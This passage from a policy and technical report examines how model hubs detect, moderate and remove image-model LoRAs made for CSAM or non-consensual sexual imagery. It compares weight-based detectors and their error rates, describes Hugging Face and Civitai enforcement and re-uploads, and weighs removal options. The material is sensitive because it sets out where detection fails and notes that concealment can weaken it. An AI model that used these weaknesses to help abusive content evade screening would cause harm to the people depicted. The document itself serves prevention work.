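| Base model | CSAM LoRAs tested | Missed | True miss rate could be up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 15% |
| SDXL | 34 | 0 | 8% |
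| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4% |

These limits assume that the files are independent and typical. If one person made ten of the 18 LoRAs from the same pictures, the test provides much less evidence than 18 independent files would. The team withheld where the LoRAs came from, which is sensible for security but prevents outsiders from judging whether they are independent. The sample also contains only LoRAs that somebody had already found, which may not be typical.

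The CSAM LoRAs reached the researchers by a different route from the Civitai files, so the classifier may have learned some differences between the two sources. The raw weights separated CSAM LoRAs from the others much less well, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.87, which suggests that the sources did not differ in a very obvious way. But a classifier with so many inputs and so few examples could also have missed such a difference. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the result as evidence that the groups are separable, not that detection would be near-perfect on a working hub.

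The paper's text gives the highest false positive rate for FLUX.1-dev, where the classifier labelled 4.21% of ordinary LoRAs and 1.90% of adult ones as CSAM. The caption of the error chart gives 2–4% for adult LoRAs, and under 1% for ordinary LoRAs on the two Stable Diffusion models. These figures are consistent if the caption rounds 1.90% up and the higher adult rates are for Stable Diffusion. Either way, a hub should plan for a false positive rate of up to about 4%.

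Some of the adult LoRAs counted as false positives may be correct detections, because their makers could have included CSAM in the training pictures. The ordinary LoRAs that were flagged are more likely to be mistakes. The team used only four noise samples for FLUX, compared with 512 for the other models, because FLUX is much larger and security rules limited the computing available. This may have contributed to FLUX's higher error rate, which matters because FLUX accounts for most of the LoRAs in the Institute's survey.

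### Reading the weights directly

Africa and colleagues' method doesn't run the model at all. A LoRA stores its correction to each table of weights as $\Delta W=BA$. Suppose one correction is

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\8&0\end{pmatrix}$$

For an input of (1, 0), this correction adds (6, 8) to the layer's output. For (2, 0) it adds (12, 16), and for (0, 1) it adds nothing. Whatever the input, the addition lies along the same line, whose direction is given by (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. Doubling every number in the table wouldn't change that vector.

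Real corrections are more complicated, but singular value decomposition can split any of them into simple parts like this one:

$$\Delta W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\cdots$$

Each $v$ is an input pattern that the correction responds to, the matching $u$ is the direction it adds to the output, and $\sigma$ is the strength. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. Africa and colleagues keep only $u_1$, the leading left singular vector, from each table they examine. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, they join 16 of these vectors into a list of 12,480 numbers and give it to a simple classifier. The calculation can run on an ordinary processor and produces no compressed picture that could raise legal questions.

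The researchers tested this on 957 harmless LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5, covering seven subjects: faces of different ages, animal genera, birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. The classifier distinguished each subject from all the others with an average AUROC of 0.976. When it had to name a single subject, its accuracy averaged 76% across the seven, and most of the confusion was among similar natural scenes. Shuffling the labels reduced the AUROC to 0.50, the level expected by chance.

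Researchers tested the method on age, the subject closest to CSAM that they could lawfully study. They trained 300 LoRAs on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults, and the method separated the three groups with an AUROC of 0.993. All the faces came from one collection, so differences between collections can't explain the result.

The seven-subject score calls for more caution, because the pictures for most subjects came from separate collections. Africa and colleagues checked this with birds, for which they had two sources. A bird detector trained on both sources scored 0.957. When trained on one source and tested on the other, it still recognised birds but scored only 0.77 or 0.85, depending on the training source. A hub's detector would constantly encounter models trained on unfamiliar pictures.

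The direction of the change was more informative than its size, which gave an AUROC of 0.850 when used alone. The method also needed few examples, reaching an AUROC of about 0.87 with three LoRAs per subject and 0.97 with 80. This matters because authorised organisations may have only a few dozen CSAM LoRAs for a given base model.

Africa and colleagues also compared their method with Gaussian probing on the same harmless LoRAs:

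| Task | Gaussian probing | Singular vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Age of face | 0.967 | 0.993 |
| Animal genus | 0.860 | 0.987 |
| Seven subjects | 0.986 | 0.976 |

Combining the two methods raised the seven-subject AUROC to between 0.993 and 0.995, so each detects something the other misses. The comparison may slightly understate how well Gaussian probing performs, because Africa and colleagues took activations from one part of the network, while Suriyakumar and colleagues got their best results by combining several.

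Several simple alterations to the files barely changed the age score, but some deliberate attempts at concealment weakened the method. Africa and colleagues withheld details of the two attempts they considered most sensitive.

### From harmless faces to CSAM

An age detector can't distinguish abuse material from other content involving children, so it might flag a LoRA for picture-book illustrations or family portraits. A hub could also run a detector for adult sexual content and look for LoRAs that trigger both, but nobody has published a test of whether a CSAM LoRA's weights resemble a combination of the two. Mai and colleagues warn that real CSAM may be represented differently in the weights, and that offenders may train their LoRAs in ways that researchers' substitutes don't reproduce.

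Africa and colleagues list related limitations. Each of their LoRAs had one main subject, but real ones may have several, and people may retrain or combine them. The method also reads only some of the places where a LoRA can change a model.

They did train 270 LoRAs on mixtures of adults' and children's faces in different proportions. The detector's score for "child" rose steadily with the proportion of children, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The detector's training had included no mixtures, so this suggests it can handle cases between its training examples. But the mixtures contained only innocent faces, which are very different from sexual imagery of a child.

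Africa and colleagues also tested the detector on 627 LoRAs of unrelated content, such as birds and scenes, and it never assigned an age group with more than 70% confidence. By the same calculation as for the CSAM test, the true rate of such confident mistakes could be up to about 0.5%. The detector also made no confident mistakes on 100 LoRAs of people without age labels, but the true rate there could be up to about 3%. That test was small, given that LoRAs of people are the harder case and are common on hubs.

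Gaussian probing offers some evidence that lawful substitutes can work. Suriyakumar and colleagues developed it on ordinary and adult LoRAs, and the same kind of measurement then distinguished real CSAM LoRAs from others, but they still had to train the final classifier on CSAM LoRAs. Africa and colleagues hope to avoid this by training only on substitutes, a more ambitious goal with less evidence behind it.

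The organisations that hold the 126 real LoRAs could test the singular-vector method on them without generating any images. Mai and colleagues recommend this kind of check, in which an authorised body repeats on real material the tests that researchers have run on substitutes. False positives are much easier to measure, because almost any hub has thousands of ordinary LoRAs to test.

### What these methods leave out

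Some other methods also avoid generating images but need examples of the target content. Suriyakumar and colleagues discuss one, prompt-agnostic image-free auditing, which requires a small set of images of the target concept. Mai and colleagues describe another, which measures how well a model reconstructs collected images of things it shouldn't be able to make and looks for unusual results. A hub can't lawfully collect CSAM for this purpose. A hotline with permission to hold it might test a few suspicious model files, but sending it every upload would be impractical.

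Both new methods are designed to detect LoRAs trained directly on a type of content. Suriyakumar and colleagues explicitly exclude harm that arises from merging models or using several LoRAs together. Africa and colleagues show mathematically that merging can obscure the signal their method uses, and that keeping more than one direction helps only in some cases. A hub also can't inspect a combination that a user assembles at home from files that each look harmless.

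Neither group tested complete fine-tuned models. A hub could subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and examine the difference as it would a LoRA. However, it would need to know the right base model, and the accuracy could be quite different.

The methods also recognise categories rather than individuals, so they may not distinguish a LoRA trained on innocent photographs of one child from any other LoRA of a child. Mai and colleagues consider detecting a particular person's likeness a harder problem, and an important one for adult NCII.

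Publishing how a detector works may help offenders adapt to it, while keeping it secret prevents others from finding its weaknesses. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask researchers to report flaws to them privately and publish after users have a fix. They expect that some organisations may deploy the method with Thorn, where three of the authors work, so tests by people outside the project would be especially valuable. Mai and colleagues note that computer security has bodies that coordinate such reports, but generative AI misuse has no equivalent.

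### Screening 100,000 uploads

Suppose a hub receives 100,000 innocent LoRAs and 50 specialised for CSAM. A detector with perfect recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag all 50 along with 1,000 innocent ones, so about one flag in 21 would be correct. At a 4% false positive rate, it would flag 4,000 innocent ones, and about one flag in 81 would be correct. Raising the threshold would reduce false flags but could also lower recall, which Suriyakumar and colleagues measured at 100% when choosing the most likely of three labels.

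A flagged LoRA is also harder to review than a flagged image, because it may come with no images to examine. The reviewer can read the description, check any sample pictures and see what else the uploader has posted, but can't lawfully generate an image to find out whether the LoRA produces CSAM. An automatic ban would therefore punish many innocent uploaders, particularly makers of legal adult content if the detector confuses it with CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues call for clear policies and human oversight for this reason.

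Requiring both detectors to agree would cut the false alarms. If each wrongly flagged 1% of innocent LoRAs and their errors were independent, both would flag only ten of the 100,000. The real number would be higher, since a LoRA of young-looking adults might well trigger both. Requiring agreement would also lower recall, as it does when a platform combines two image classifiers this way.

Running the singular-vector method first would save a great deal of computing. If it flagged 1,000 files, Gaussian probing could check them in about 12 days on one graphics processor, at 17 minutes each. But nobody has tested the singular-vector method on CSAM, and any LoRA it missed would never reach Gaussian probing. Until someone measures the singular-vector method's recall on real cases, the evidence better supports a hub with enough computing power running Gaussian probing on every LoRA it can, and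 using the singular vectors to help decide which flags to review first.

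## Removing models from hubs and what removal achieves

A hub can delete an uploaded LoRA within minutes of deciding that it is meant for making CSAM, but people who have already downloaded the file keep their copies and can upload them elsewhere. Most of the evidence on how much this matters concerns adult NCII, because researchers can lawfully study those models and the forums where people share the results.

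### The rules at Hugging Face and Civitai

Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made "without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. Senator Margaret Hassan quoted both rules, as they stood on 29 July 2026, in a letter to the company published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). According to Kale and colleagues, hubs like Hugging Face also generally prohibit models that can produce CSAM, but enforcement varies.

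Hugging Face's position on non-sexual models of real people is less clear. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt quote a rule against content published "without the explicit consent of the people represented", which would cover almost every celebrity LoRA. But in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (July 2025), 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbids such models. The company may have changed the wording in between, or the researchers and 404 Media may disagree about whether a model counts as "content".

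| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content showing real adults | Prohibited without explicit consent | Prohibited |
| Minors | No sexual content | No photorealistic depictions at all |
| Other models of real people | Unclear | Prohibited since May 2025 |
| Complaints | A report on the site or an email to the safety team | A request from the person depicted |

Hugging Face's staff decide what to do with a report, and the results have been uneven. In July 2025 the news site Transformer sent the company links to several models for generating sexual content depicting celebrities. One, which had been online for almost five months, was for making sexual images with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed only some of the models and did not ban the accounts that had uploaded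 the most. A video model whose description referred to a film released when the actress was 15 was still available afterwards.

Senior staff at a hub sometimes remove models themselves. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes a co-founder removing a model that imitated the Chinese president's singing, partly because it impersonated him without consent. Similar models of President Biden stayed up.

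Hawkins and colleagues relay an update in which Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM and was removing roughly five to ten models a month. The 400 attempts could have come from a few persistent people. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed for photorealistic depictions of minors, and they take this as a sign that active enforcement works. They may be right, but they judged models by names and descriptions, so they would have missed a model whose uploader described it as something else.

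Hassan asked Hugging Face how many tools it had removed because they could make NCII, and gave it until 20 August 2026 to answer. Her request suggests that the company had not already published the number.

### 35,000 models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues provide the most detailed count of likeness models on public hubs. They collected the records of every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024 and found 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Four-fifths were LoRAs. The researchers did not generate any images.

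They then labelled by hand 15,349 fairly popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on the two hubs, using each model's name and description. About 2,080 were made to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those depicted women. Such models made up 18% of the Civitai sample but only 4% of the Hugging Face sample. The gap might reflect different rules or different users, since Civitai attracts people who want to make pictures, while Hugging Face serves AI developers of every kind.

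The 35,000 models Hawkins and colleagues counted were models of identifiable people, though later papers sometimes describe them as models that can make NCII. The tags are only weak evidence of what each model was for. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw", but they had a good reason to avoid the more explicit tags because Civitai's rules already prohibited sexual depictions of real people. Users can also combine a non-sexual likeness LoRA with another model, so the number that can help make NCII is probably much larger than the tags suggest.

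The tag is also imperfect, because some of the "celebrities" had small followings, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The count also leaves out models that people kept private or shared in closed groups, and Hawkins and colleagues note that CSAM models usually circulate this way.

A hub can use these figures to decide whom to act against. The 100 most popular models had about 1.4 million downloads, or roughly 10% of the total, so a hub that removed only the best-known files would leave most downloads unaffected. Uploads were much more concentrated. Of the 2,804 accounts that had posted a celebrity model, half had posted just one. The other half supplied 96% of the models, and a single account had posted 975. Banning repeat uploaders would slow the supply of new models far more than removing files one at a time, at least until those people opened new accounts.

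### Civitai's ban and the copies that reappeared

Civitai began with milder measures in spring 2025. Under pressure from payment companies, it stopped users from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. These changes did not satisfy its card processor, and the site lost the ability to take card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

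On 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, including public figures and innocent depictions. Its *Policy Update* (2025) says the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to be finished that week. Civitai also partly attributed the ban to new AI laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Researchers and journalists had long been documenting the misuse of these models, but the threat to Civitai's income seems to have brought about the ban within weeks.

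404 Media cites a count by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who found that the ban removed at least 50,000 models. Hawkins and colleagues had found 34,439 models at the end of 2024, with almost 2,400 added that December. Five more months at that pace would have brought the total to about 46,000, which is close to Wagner and Cetinic's count.

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files before it deleted them. Some users had already started to organise an archive, and the announcement sped up their work. By July 2025, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, and hundreds of people were still involved in the effort.

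These 5,000 models are about a tenth of the number that Civitai removed. The real share that survived must be higher, because the count covers only one hub, about two months after the ban, and leaves out copies on home computers. Still, most of the deleted models had not appeared on the largest alternative hub by then. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art, another model-sharing site, announced temporary restrictions on pornographic and celebrity models in July 2025, again because of payment companies.

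Hugging Face could have caught many of the re-uploads with little effort by checking new files against the hashes of models Civitai had deleted. Civitai identifies each model by its SHA-256 hash, and Wagner and Cetinic's list included the hashes of the deleted models, so the check would have recognised every unaltered copy. But Civitai had removed the files under its own rules, which Hugging Face had not clearly adopted, so Hugging Face would still have had to decide whether to remove a matching file. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, for example, and someone might want those for satire.

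Removing models specialised for CSAM should be uncontroversial. Kale and colleagues report that some companies already block uploads whose hashes appear on lists of known CSAM models. This method catches only exact copies. The lists are also hard to compile, because finding the models can mean visiting dark-web sites dedicated to abuse, which carries serious legal and psychological risks. Kale and colleagues want researchers to develop a hash for models that tolerates small changes, as perceptual hashes do for pictures. Nobody has yet shown one that works reliably on LoRAs.

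### Withdrawing a base model

Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows how little a developer can do about a popular base model after its release. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported links to CSAM in LAION-5B, the model's training dataset. Outside organisations confirmed that more than 1,000 of the linked images were CSAM. LAION, the non-profit that compiled the dataset, took it offline, then released a cleaned version in August 2024.

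Cleaning the collection did not change the models already trained on it. Late that August, Runway, which had published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face, withdrew its copy. But other users had kept copies on the site, and Hawkins and colleagues found that the model still had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face around the start of 2025. Many of these downloads were probably made automatically by software that fetches the model each time it starts, so they don't represent 3 million people. They do show that the withdrawal barely reduced the model's availability.

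A developer who discovers CSAM in the training data after release has no good way to repair the model. Kale and colleagues describe retraining from scratch without the material as the gold standard, but this can be prohibitively expensive. Cheaper methods try to erase a concept from the finished weights, but none can guarantee that it is gone. The glasses experiment by Cretu and colleagues (December 2025) suggests that filtering the training data in advance does not reliably prevent a model from producing such material either. Any repaired version is also a new file, which users can decline to install.

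Withdrawing a base model would affect far more innocent people than removing a LoRA. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a huge number of ordinary users, whose own fine-tunes and software depend on it. A LoRA trained to depict one abused child has no comparable group of legitimate users whose interests a hub would have to weigh before removing it.

### Tools that run on the hub itself

Hugging Face also runs applications. Its "Spaces" feature lets people use a model through a web page without downloading anything, so in that case Hugging Face is running a hosted service as well as distributing files.

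AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology companies, tested these applications in summer 2026. Its report, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), says that seven of the nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces tested undressed a woman in an AI-generated picture when given a simple instruction. According to the Joint Economic Committee's letter, AI Forensics reviewed nearly 500 Spaces and found evidence of output moderation in only 3%. None screened the prompts or pictures users submitted.

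The researchers also set up editing Spaces that recorded requests without producing any images. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports 1,081 submissions within a week. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. That is about 53 requests for sexual images of children, made to tools that nobody had advertised for sexual use. The sample is too small and unusual to give a good estimate of demand across the site, but people made these requests on an ordinary public website rather than in the closed forums that hotlines watch.

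The findings led to political pressure within days. Hassan sent her letter on 30 July. In France, the high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. It said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. On 5 August, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce NCII. The prototype only partly answers the company's claim, because testing an application periodically is much easier than checking every image it processes. But periodic tests would be enough for Hugging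 Face to find the worst applications and shut them down.

Such tests could protect children too. An application that undresses an adult in a photograph will probably do the same to a child unless its developer has added a specific safeguard. A hub can test applications with a synthetic image of an adult, which avoids any attempt to generate CSAM, and shut down those that fail. Someone with the underlying model could still run it at home, but a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may not have the patience or the hardware to do so.

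Enforcement at Hugging Face was still inconsistent in November 2026, at least for another kind of dangerous model. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in early October the company removed a language model advertised for cyberattacks but left up several similar ones, some from the same uploader, without explaining why.

### What happened after a major site closed

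Even if a removal succeeds completely in one place, people may carry on elsewhere. The best study of this, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), covers forums where people share and request sexual fakes of adults, not model hubs. It examines two events a week apart. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for such material, shut down on 5 May after losing a critical service provider.

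The researchers followed three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025: 4chan and two large pornographic forums, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. They needed to estimate what would have happened on these sites without the two events. For this they used a synthetic control, a weighted average of other sections of the same site:

$$\hat{Y}_t=\sum_j w_jY_{j,t},\qquad w_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_j=1$$

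Here $Y_{j,t}$ is the number of posts in section $j$ in week $t$. The sections in the average contain ordinary pornography, and a program computes the weights $w_j$ so that $\hat{Y}_t$ follows the fakes section as closely as possible before 28 April. Any gap between the two after that date is the estimated effect.

To see whether a gap was unusual, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, as though the events had targeted it. They then ranked the sections by how much worse the prediction became after 28 April.

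| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
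| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

Five of the seven measures rose more than in any comparison section, and none clearly fell. The 4chan result has the largest gap but is statistically weaker than the others, because a random ranking would put the 4chan section first one time in ten.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved activity between sites without reducing it. The data are strong evidence against a large drop on these three sites, but weaker evidence that the events caused the increase. On Website A, the rise began in mid-March, around the time that British rules for online platforms took effect. 4chan was offline for 11 days in April, so its trend is harder to interpret. AI image tools were also improving throughout the period, which would increase posts in the AI sections without affecting the ordinary pornography used for comparison.

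The study also provides little evidence of what strict enforcement could do. American platforms did not have to remove images on request until May 2026, well after the data end, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that the three sites were taking anything down.

Civitai's ban fell in the middle of the study period. Requests on 4chan stayed above the predicted level for months afterwards, so the ban evidently did not cut off the supply of tools. It might have slowed growth, but this study design can't separate the ban's effect from the effects of other events that spring.

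### Who loses access

In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro classified 86% as requests for sexual fakes. Many described the target as a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate. Other users then made the pictures and posted them.

People who still have a removed model can make images for others, which weakens one of the main arguments for removal, that it deters casual users who lack the skill or determination to look elsewhere. Ten people with old copies could serve thousands of others, so removal may reduce the number of people who have a model by much more than it reduces the number of images.

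But having to ask a stranger deters some people who would have used a convenient tool in private. The requester has to post the victim's photograph on a forum, wait for a response and accept that others will see the result. Requesting CSAM is riskier still, since a public request is evidence of a crime and may lead police to whoever posted it.

Early removal prevents more downloads. Suppose a LoRA would attract 40 downloads a month for a year, or 480 in all, close to the average of 433 for the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted. If the hub removes it after five months, people have already downloaded 200 copies, and removal can prevent at most the other 280 downloads. If a tenth of the people who would have downloaded it later find a copy elsewhere, removal prevents 252. Removing it on the first day would prevent over 400, even if a tenth still found copies elsewhere. Suriyakumar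 and colleagues argue for screening LoRAs before they spread, which Gaussian probing is meant to make possible.

Removal probably has the least effect on committed offenders. They exchange specialised models in closed groups outside any hub's control, and they can train a replacement if they have the pictures and a general-purpose base model. Removal also deprives researchers and police of the information on the model's public page, but the hub can save that information before it deletes the file, so this would be a poor reason to leave a CSAM model online.

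### Moderating a model like a picture

Hubs have mostly borrowed their procedures from social media, where a user reports a post and a moderator looks at it. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale (2024) explain that this is an awkward fit because an AI system can "contain" content, as a post does, or be an open-ended tool, or both.

Moderators can't check a LoRA by looking at it, as they can a picture, so before its 2025 ban Civitai applied its rules mainly to the sample images on a model's page. This kept the website presentable but did little for the people depicted, because an uploader could still offer a model suited to making NCII as long as the sample images were decent. Hawkins and colleagues call this a loophole.

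The ban replaced that judgement with a simpler test of whether the model depicts a real person. Moderators can apply this test quickly, and uploaders can't evade it by choosing better sample pictures. But the ban also removes models that depict people with their consent, and models made for satire or art. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a less drastic rule requiring uploaders to provide evidence of consent. This would preserve more legitimate uses, but moderators would have to check documents for thousands of files, and consent forms aren't difficult to forge.

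A hub could judge the model's purpose instead. This suits a LoRA trained on abuse recordings, which has no plausible innocent purpose, but it gives uploaders of ambiguous models an incentive to say as little as possible. Judging a model by its capability avoids having to establish anyone's motives. This works for a hosted editing tool, because the hub can insist that the developer add safeguards and then test the tool again. The same standard could exclude most general-purpose image models if the hub applied it to downloadable files.

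No single test works for everything a hub hosts. Hubs should judge likeness models by whether the person depicted consented, specialised LoRAs by their purpose, and tools the hub runs itself by what they can do.

### Delist, gate, remove or preserve

A hub has several options once it has doubts about a model, and they can be combined.

| Response | What it does | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Delist | Hides the model from searches and recommendations | Stop anyone who has the link |
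| Gate | Makes users identify themselves or accept terms before downloading | Control what they do afterwards |
| Remove | Ends downloads from that page | Reach existing copies |
| Preserve and report | Gives police the file and the account records | Prevent any downloads unless the hub also removes the model |

Delisting is useful while a reviewer is still deciding. At the error rates measured so far, a detector would be wrong about most of the LoRAs it flags, and hiding a file for a few days harms an innocent uploader much less than deleting it. Delisting is weak as a permanent measure because people can still share links to the file in private chats.

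Gating helps mainly with general-purpose models that have many legitimate users. Mai and colleagues note that developers often ask users for contact details and agreement to rules. This can record who obtained a model but can't restrict its use. The record might help an investigator if the details are genuine. Gating would be the wrong response to a model specialised for CSAM, because no conditions would make it acceptable to distribute.

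A hub should immediately block access to a suspected CSAM model and keep a secure copy for the authorities. Civitai's notice period may have been fair to people who had uploaded harmless celebrity models, but it also gave the archivists time to save copies. Announcing the removal of abuse models in advance would give people the same chance to save them.

Immediately deleting a model and its records would be a mistake because police may need them as evidence. Police need a copy of a LoRA to test whether it was used to make the images on a seized computer. The upload date can show whether the model existed when someone made an image. Account records may identify the person who published the model, and download logs may identify others who took it.

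American companies must report CSAM and retain evidence of it, as Kale and colleagues point out. Those duties clearly cover abusive sample images on a model's page. It is less certain that they cover the model file, because no court has settled whether weights can count as an image. Hubs should therefore take legal advice, preferably before the first case arises, on how to hold a suspicious LoRA with no pictures attached and whom to give it to.

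Kale and colleagues also want hubs to agree on common rules for identifying and removing harmful models. Models specialised for CSAM are the obvious place to start, because hubs already agree that they should not host them. If the first hub to find such a model shared the file's hash and the uploader's account details, other hubs could block the same file from moving to their sites, as thousands of celebrity models moved between sites in 2025.
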